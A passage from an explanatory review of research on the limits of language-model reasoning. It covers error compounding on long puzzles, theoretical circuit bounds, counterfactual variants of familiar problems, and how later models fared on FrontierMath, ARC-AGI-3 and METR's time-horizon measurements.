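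Compounding errors can't explain the failures on River Crossing either, since a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves 99% of the time. River Crossing's moves are harder to choose than the Tower of Hanoi's. In the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, and every even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves that disk alone. River Crossing has no such mechanical rule, and a legal crossing can lead to a dead end several moves later. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which analyses the same four puzzles, treats three properties as limits on what a model can learn: the length of the solution, the number of available moves, and how local the effect of each move is. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that training data matters too, since examples of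 River Crossing with many pairs are probably rare on the web.

They also tested whether randomness in picking tokens caused the failures. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, it failed slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi and much earlier on Blocks World, so randomness was not the cause. This doesn't refute the compounding argument, though, because a model that always picks its most likely token can still be wrong 1% of the time.

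### Carrying out a plan for thousands of steps

These failures would be easier to interpret if we could separate finding a plan from carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

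If accuracy per step stays constant at $p$, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At $s=0.5$, this gives 69 steps for a per-step accuracy of 99% and 693 steps for 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial on a single-step test therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues used this to argue that slow progress on short tests need not mean a general slowdown.

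In practice, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that it contained a chosen share of mistakes, from none to all, and then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free record, models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length alone was not much of a problem for them. But the more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. The effect makes sense for a system that learned to continue text in the most likely way, because a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

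Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps or check its answers did not have the same effect, though removing the earlier turns from the context helped. One possible reason is that training with rewards makes a model less likely to imitate what came before. Another is that Qwen3's earlier reasoning is no longer in the context when it starts a new turn.

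The team then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, none of the large ordinary models the team tested got beyond six words. GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. If it were equally reliable on the Tower of Hanoi, it would solve 12 disks about two times in three. That is a big assumption, since adding numbers is not the same as moving disks, but the calculation shows how much an apparent limit can rise when the error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

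Sinha and colleagues point out that in Apple's experiment with the supplied algorithm, the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. They conclude that people have mistaken errors of execution for an inability to reason. The argument works for the Tower of Hanoi but is much less convincing for River Crossing, where the first mistake comes on the fourth move, before errors have had much time to accumulate.

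### What theorists have proved

None of these experiments can show that transformers are incapable of something, only that certain models failed at it. Proofs can show incapability, but they apply under narrower conditions than people often assume.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the main result, which is that a type of circuit called TC⁰ can do anything a transformer does in one forward pass, if the transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores numbers with limited precision. TC⁰ circuits are networks of simple gates, some of which can test whether more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of it, and the number of layers may not grow at all. A problem that is too hard for TC⁰ circuits is therefore also too hard for such a transformer to solve in one pass.

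The earlier example of following a ball under five cups is probably such a problem. Most theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do it for every number of swaps, though nobody has proved it. Adding up a long list of numbers, on the other hand, is within TC⁰. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, as it does with swaps, so a circuit can count how many of them have a 1 in each binary place, for all places at once. A fixed number of further layers then turns these counts into the total. So this limit doesn't explain why ordinary models fail beyond six additions. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn task can in theory be done in parallel, and say that their findings describe current models and could change with further training.

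A model that writes out its steps is not limited to a single pass. If it writes down where the ball is after each swap, the next pass only has to apply one more swap. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises several proofs that generalise this example. They show that a transformer can go beyond TC⁰ and solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, if its chain of thought is allowed to grow with the length of the input. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

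These proofs show that some set of parameters could perform the task, but not that training will find it or that a trained model will carry out each step without error. So theory gives no reason to expect a collapse at eight disks, but it doesn't guarantee success either.

### A horizon at 19 to 31 steps?

Guo and colleagues argue that reasoning models face an architectural limit even when they write out their steps. In their main test, PermutationProbe, a model has to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. For example, turning 3-1-4-2-5 into 1-2-3-4-5 takes at least three swaps. They measure difficulty by depth, the smallest number of swaps required, which ranged from 1 to 60. Planning is easy, because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target brings the list one step closer. The prompt told models to write down the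 whole list after each swap.

They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each one they measured the depth at which accuracy fell below 50%, and called this the deterministic horizon. It ranged from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. On problems deeper than 20 steps, the models solved 17% to 42% without help and 76% to 94% when they could call a solver. GPT-4o's results show the shape of the decline:

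| Swaps required | GPT-4o unaided | GPT-4o with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

The decline is steady, with no sudden drop. The horizon is just the point where the curve crosses 50%. If the threshold were 95% reliability instead, GPT-4o's horizon would be between two and three steps, according to the researchers' formula.

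The large gap between the two columns is also less informative than it looks, because the solver receives the starting order and the target and returns the complete solution. A model with access to it only has to call it and copy out the result. Guo and colleagues say the gap is an upper bound on the benefit of tools. Letting a program do this kind of work is still good advice for someone building a product.

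The decline is somewhat faster than simple compounding predicts. For GPT-4o, the researchers fitted an error rate of about 2% per step at the start, which rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The probability of reaching depth $d$ without an error is then at most about

$$P(d)\approx\exp\!\left(-0.02\,d-0.0005\,d^2\right)$$

which falls to 50% at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would take 35 steps to fall that far. Part of the rise may be the effect that Sinha and colleagues found, since errors here were almost three times as likely after a wrong step (8.9%) as after a right one (3.1%).

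### Is the ceiling architectural?

Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention, which spreads over more positions as the text gets longer and so dilutes the information about the current state. They support this with three findings. Telling models to take as many steps as they needed raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Extra training on 5,000 ideal solutions improved results on problems deeper than 20 steps by only 0.9 points. In open models, more widely spread attention was correlated with lower accuracy.

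The researchers openly acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. They calculated that attention has far more capacity than the task needs, so the language model doesn't run out of room. A list of 16 items requires about 44 bits, while their bound for a single layer of a model like GPT-4o is over 18,000 bits. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that their model requires, and they did not measure the rest. Attention also spreads as text gets longer whether or not this causes errors, so its correlation with accuracy is hard to interpret.

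The training experiment used only one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Extra training raised its accuracy by 6.2 points on problems of up to ten steps, but by almost nothing on problems of more than 40 steps. It could be that no amount of training would help, or that 5,000 examples are too few for a small model. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and Guo and colleagues say that larger models and datasets are needed.

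They also report that the horizon grows with the square root of the network's width. But this is based on four models, and the number of parameters predicts the horizon just as well. The results for one of the four, Llama-3.3-70B, are puzzling. Its horizon is 28 steps, against 22 for GPT-4o, yet it solved fewer of the problems deeper than 20 steps (24.6% against 28.3%). If it solved at least half of the problems at every depth up to 28, it can have solved at most about 11% of those deeper than 28, assuming that the problems were evenly spread within each range of depths. That would be a far steeper drop than GPT-4o's, and the researchers don't explain it.

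Among the closed models, the small o3-mini had a longer horizon than o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how it reasons, which depends largely on training. They ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort and describe the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds. A horizon that changes with training and effort is not fixed by the architecture, at least not at the values they measured.

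Sinha's results point in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1 had a horizon of 29 steps on the swapping task, but it could add up more than 100 numbers in one go, and GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000. The two tasks are not equivalent, because the order of swaps affects the result and the order of additions doesn't. Still, both require an exact result after many steps, and there is evidently no general limit of about 30 steps on that. A thesis with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes the stronger version of the claim, treating the horizon as computable from a model's architecture before deployment. The evidence in the conference paper does not support this.

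The newest of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, and the models Apple tested are older. The specific numbers therefore apply to models from 2024 and 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for later ones without a new test.

### When written reasoning hurts

Some independent evidence supports the more modest idea that long reasoning can dilute what matters. In the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), William Tong and Ege Çakar tested models on a new dataset of more than 23 million logic statements. Written reasoning helped when a task contained many different problems that took a few steps each. When the problems were all similar and each needed a long chain of steps, models that answered directly did better by up to 50 percentage points. Tong and Çakar theorize that written reasoning helps a model cope with variety, but that a long text dilutes the information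 needed for the answer.

This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that models could hardly chain any steps without written reasoning. The narrowness of the task may explain the difference. A model trained on a great many similar problems might learn a shortcut that makes the intermediate steps unnecessary, and then writing them out only adds opportunities for error. Users can't rely on a general-purpose model having such a shortcut for a task it has rarely seen.

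## Do models fail when a familiar problem is changed?

An adult who understands addition can add pears as well as apples and, given a little time, can add in an unfamiliar number system. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether LLMs can adapt in similar ways by changing familiar problems while keeping the required reasoning the same. They change either the surface, such as the names in a word problem, or a convention, such as the order of the alphabet. If accuracy drops, they conclude that the model was relying on patterns memorised from its training text. This conclusion follows only if the changed problem is no harder than the original, which is the assumption critics dispute most often.

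### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, each with a usual version and one or more changed versions, which they called counterfactual. In one changed version, knights and bishops swap starting places on a chessboard. In another, a programming language numbers list items from one instead of zero. The simplest is adding two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16.

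Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine, and we carry at nine instead of ten. To add 46 and 38, we start with the right-hand column, where 6 and 8 make fourteen. That is one nine and five left over, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 4, 3 and the carried 1 make eight, which fits in one digit, so the answer is 85. In base 10, 46 + 38 is 84, and a model that falls back on ordinary addition will give that answer.

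The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM-2. All did consistently worse on the changed versions, and their accuracy on addition sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models still scored above chance on most tasks, so some of their ability carried over.

A model might also fail because it misunderstood the instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, such as asking which number comes next in base 9 (after 8 comes 10). GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the changed tasks. The other models failed the checks more often, so their results are harder to interpret.

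Comparing the bases gives the most convincing evidence for memorisation. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but every model did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing and so probably more common in training text. Difficulty doesn't easily explain this, since base 16 needs six extra digits, usually written as letters. Guitar chords showed the same pattern. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best with "drop D", which is popular with guitarists.

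They also found that GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases as the numbers grew from two to four digits, and they took this as a sign of memorised sums. This argument is weaker, because compounding errors would produce the same pattern if GPT-4 were less accurate per digit in the other bases.

The study had no human comparison group. Wu and colleagues suggested that people might do worse under time pressure but could adapt given enough time. That seems plausible, and it suggests another explanation for the drop. Most adults know by heart that 6 and 8 make 14, but in base 9 they would have to work out how to write the result, even though they carry in the same way. A model could likewise have a general method whose memorised parts only work in base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

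### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Also in 2023, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. One of their tests used letter strings. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problems.

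*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people on the same kinds of problems. It added made-up alphabets, some with 2 to 20 letters out of place and others with symbols instead of letters. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the made-up ones, and worst with symbols. On harder problems, which might also reverse the order or double each letter, the gap was smaller because everyone did poorly. With three such complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%.

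In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defended their original claim against an earlier version of this criticism. They argued that shuffled alphabets test both analogy and counting, which language models are known to be bad at.

One of their problems uses an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t and has q a h v g m further along. If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become? Only the last letter changes, moving two places from v past g to m. The same move takes f past z to t, so the answer is k w b t. A person can find it by running a finger along the list. When GPT-4 could run code, it wrote a program that numbered the letters from zero, which put v at 15 and m at 17. GPT-4 then moved two places from f, at 6, to t, at 8.

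Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than the human participants (99 for one-step problems and 97 for two-step ones). With code, it did not differ significantly from them. The result was about the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 had probably not memorised the published problems.

But the version of GPT-4 without code was instructed to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well, so some of the improvement may have come from the chain of thought. Code also did not help with everything. GPT-4 got 58% of the 120 problems right, but missed all 20 that involved replacing an out-of-place letter. In 16 of those, its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Such answers made up 46% of all its errors, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell found among people's errors.

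Lewis and Mitchell replied that solving these problems doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter, only what "next" means in the given alphabet. GPT-4 evidently knew this, since it always answered correctly when asked which letter came next. This makes the counting explanation less convincing, at least for one-step problems. Still, the experiment with code showed that GPT-4 could often find the rule, which would be surprising if it simply lacked analogical ability. In Lewis and Mitchell's tests, GPT-4 had to answer at once, and it couldn't reliably find and apply the rule. Their human participants had a couple of minutes per problem, so the comparison was not entirely fair to the models.

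Children seem to cope with unfamiliar alphabets too. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on analogies using Latin letters, Greek letters and invented symbols. The models did worse than people on the altered problems, according to Lewis and Mitchell's summary.

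### Moving the blank

Counting doesn't explain Lewis and Mitchell's result on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one missing. For example, the rows might be 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. The original test always put the blank last. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another. They also gave all three versions to people, 301 in total.

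| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

The models did better than people on the original problem but much worse when the blank was moved. Yet GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. Moving the blank may hurt performance because models learn to predict the next token, and the answer is the next token only when the blank comes last. When the blank comes earlier, the model has to fill a gap in text that continues after it.

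This result counts against a simple version of the memorisation argument. Webb and colleagues had invented digit matrices for their study, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are unlikely to have memorised many of them, and replacing the digits made little difference to the models' accuracy. The models seem to have had a skill that worked on new puzzles but depended on a particular layout. A drop in accuracy can therefore show that a method is narrow without showing that the model memorised the answers.

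Lewis and Mitchell also tested whether GPT-4 and people could choose the better of two analogies to a short story. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first but only 13 of 18 when it came second, whereas people scored 78% either way. When the correct story was paraphrased to remove superficial similarities, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72%, but people also fell, from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's drop was five answers out of 36, too few to tell whether it is more sensitive to wording than people are.

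### Word problems with new numbers

The best-known of these experiments is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. It then generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and tried them on 25 models. The models saw eight worked examples first and wrote out their steps.

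Scores varied from one test to another, with a gap between best and worst of over 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. They wrote that they would not expect it of a grade-school student who really understood mathematics, though they didn't test any students.

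Chance alone would produce about as much variation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on a test of 100 questions has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

or four percentage points. Over 50 such tests, the best and worst scores typically differ by about 18 points. The observed gaps are no larger, so they tell us little beyond the fact that the models sometimes make mistakes.

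The average drop is harder to dismiss. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their scores on the new versions. If each model independently had an even chance of scoring above or below that centre, 21 or more would score above it less than once in 2,000 times. But the results weren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, that alone would have made most models do better on them, although the researchers kept the new numbers in similar ranges. They suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, so it isn't a general property of LLMs.

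Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Size doesn't affect the count, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such questions fell by far more than noise could explain, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

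Mirzadeh and colleagues then showed models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. The models they had expected to benefit didn't regain their accuracy, although some weaker models improved a lot. The failure supports their view that models had learned to turn certain phrases into operations, such as treating "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. But a schoolchild might also assume that every number in a maths problem is there for a reason. Having to decide what to ignore makes the problem harder, and without a human control group we can't tell how much worse than people the models were at it.

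The researchers also made questions harder by adding clauses that did matter, such as a further price change during a phone call. Accuracy fell again, but these clauses change the reasoning required, so the result belongs with the experiments on complexity.

### How much of a score comes from memory?

Suppose a model gets 95% of sums right in base 10 and 40% in base 9. If the two kinds of sum are equally hard and the model had no special practice in base 9, it must have a general method that gets at least 40% of sums right in either base. At most 55 points of its base 10 score depend on something specific to base 10, such as memorized answers. The true figure may be lower, because the general method might also have solved some of the sums that the model answered from memory.

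Both assumptions are questionable. If base 9 is harder, the gap overstates how much the models rely on memory. If the training text included many base-9 sums, some of the 40% could also come from memory, and the gap understates that reliance. Wu and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the changed version too, and concluded that a model can both reason and recite.

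Mirzadeh and colleagues went further, concluding that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since many models kept most of their accuracy when only names and numbers changed. The researchers also accept that models can match fairly abstract reasoning steps, which goes beyond memorising words. This blurs the line between pattern matching and reasoning, since a student who applies a learned method to new problems is also reusing learned steps. These experiments can show how far a method carries over to changed problems, but not which computation produced an answer.

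### The dispute in 2026

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many similar experiments. Accuracy fell when researchers reordered multiple-choice options, rearranged premises or renamed variables in programs, even though the logic stayed the same. Song and colleagues classify these as robustness failures, in which a model scores well but its performance is unstable. They distinguish them from fundamental failures, which they trace to the architecture or the way models learn. The usual remedy for robustness failures is to train on more varied versions of the problems. This makes models more useful, but a good score on those versions is then no longer strong evidence of a general method.

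Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, read the review as proof that even the latest reasoning systems have major problems with reasoning (Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*). But the review was designed to collect failures, so it can't show how common they are. Many of the studies it cites on changed problems date from 2023 and 2024, when the strongest models were much weaker than those of 2026.

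The scores for base 9, shuffled alphabets and irrelevant clauses also come from models released by 2024, so we can't infer from them how a 2026 model would do. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed Apple's 2025 experiments, in which accuracy collapsed on large puzzles. He attributed the collapse to a quirk of training and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. He gave no measurements, and his claim was not about changed versions of familiar problems.

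Newer models have solved problems whose answers they couldn't have memorised. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts such achievements but suspects that models mostly produce them by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On his view, a model can combine remembered pieces into a new solution without having learned a general procedure. This is consistent with both new proofs and failures on easy variants of familiar problems, but it is hard to test without specifying in advance which problems retrieval could not solve.

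The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because it may not reflect how they reach their answers. Kambhampati's laboratory found in 2025 that replacing correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's performance on a formal task. Mitchell's group found that reasoning models could do very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. Mitchell told Quanta that getting the right answer for the right reason matters because people need to be able to trust these systems, including in fields where answers are hard to check. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, cares less about the word "reasoning" than about whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably. Changed problems still test that directly, if the changes are new to the model and people attempt the same versions.

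## Have the measured ceilings lasted?

The failures described so far come mostly from models released between 2020 and 2025. To find out whether such limits last, we can check how later models score on tests that were very hard for earlier ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method. It is saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

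### From 6% to 98% on research mathematics

The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that it does not publish. When Epoch released the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model, o4-mini, solved three of 48 problems (6.25%), according to the Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

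| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

The test changed between the third row and the fourth. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems across all tiers of FrontierMath and removed twelve, as Digital Applied (2026) reports. All the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed about the same, which suggests that models had been losing points for correct answers because of the errors. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores 90%, and part of the measured ceiling comes from errors in the answer key. The jump from 38% to 88% therefore reflects both better models and a better test, and only scores for the same model on both versions could separate the two effects.

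GPT-5.4 Pro's results don't support the suspicion that OpenAI trained its models on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference that Epoch did not find statistically significant. A model that solves 98% of the test must also have solved nearly all of the problems Epoch held back.

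Another estimate shows that even a carefully measured ceiling may apply only to the models tested. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted the problems it solved at least once. The count grew more slowly with more attempts and seemed to be heading for a maximum below 50%, which suggests that bad luck did not cause most of the failures. Across all their runs, the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that they would not reach 70% even with unlimited attempts. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the corrected test. Some of the unsolved problems may have had wrong official answers, but Epoch had in any case limited its claim to the models of the time.

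### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

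A model scores higher by completing more levels and using fewer actions. To set a standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck.

The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra with the usual setup and 99.9% with a different one.

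ARC Prize had also predicted that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. That prediction failed about six months later, when Astra, with the second setup, used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says that brute-force methods still need many more actions, but that once a frontier model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

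### Does the ability belong to the model or to the whole system?

The two results for Astra come from different harnesses, the software around the model. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The other compresses the record when it gets too long, instead of cutting off the oldest part.

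| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run in the adapter cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run in the standard harness cost about $26,000. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

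The harness preserves Astra's own earlier thinking, which human players keep without any help. It contains no rules for the games and does not search for moves, so it did not solve them. A person who had to resume a game from a page of notes at every turn, with no memory of writing them, would probably do worse too. The harness also isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score but left most of the benchmark unsolved.

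The model can therefore work out the rules by itself, but it needs some way of keeping track of its work to finish the games reliably. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapter is better for estimating what a customer could get done. The higher score is better evidence of whether the model can infer the rules of an unfamiliar game at all, because a model that has inferred the rules can still score badly if it loses track of its work.

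In a third setup, Astra could run code. It wrote its own maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against the game. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined, since the human players had no code interpreter. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims a score of 99.95% for the weaker Claude Opus 5, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product. If it is accurate, the low official scores of several earlier models may also have been due more to their harnesses than to a limited ability to learn games.

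### How long a task can a model complete?

A percentage has a maximum, so any benchmark scored as one can saturate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no built-in maximum, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success. The model usually takes much less time than the professionals.

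As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the estimate comes from fitting a logistic curve to successes and failures. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

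$$h_{80}=\frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is ten hours, the 80% horizon is one hour and the 99% horizon is 17 seconds. This helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and much of the gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons can come from these differences rather than from unreliability. If a model made errors at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, not a tenth. METR examined GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

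METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a ceiling either. With a tenfold gap and a doubling time of four months, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in a little over a year.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR can't locate the point where a model's success rate falls to 50% without tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. It estimated this point at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence to set an upper bound on the estimate. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This limit of the test gives no reason to think that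 models can't complete longer tasks.

Forecasters also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative, for reasons she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

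*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the 16-hour mark was a limit of METR's earlier tasks rather than of the models.

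### What remains low

METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. When asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about a newer version of Astra, though from personal impression rather than a planned test like METR's. He finds it very good at extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted.

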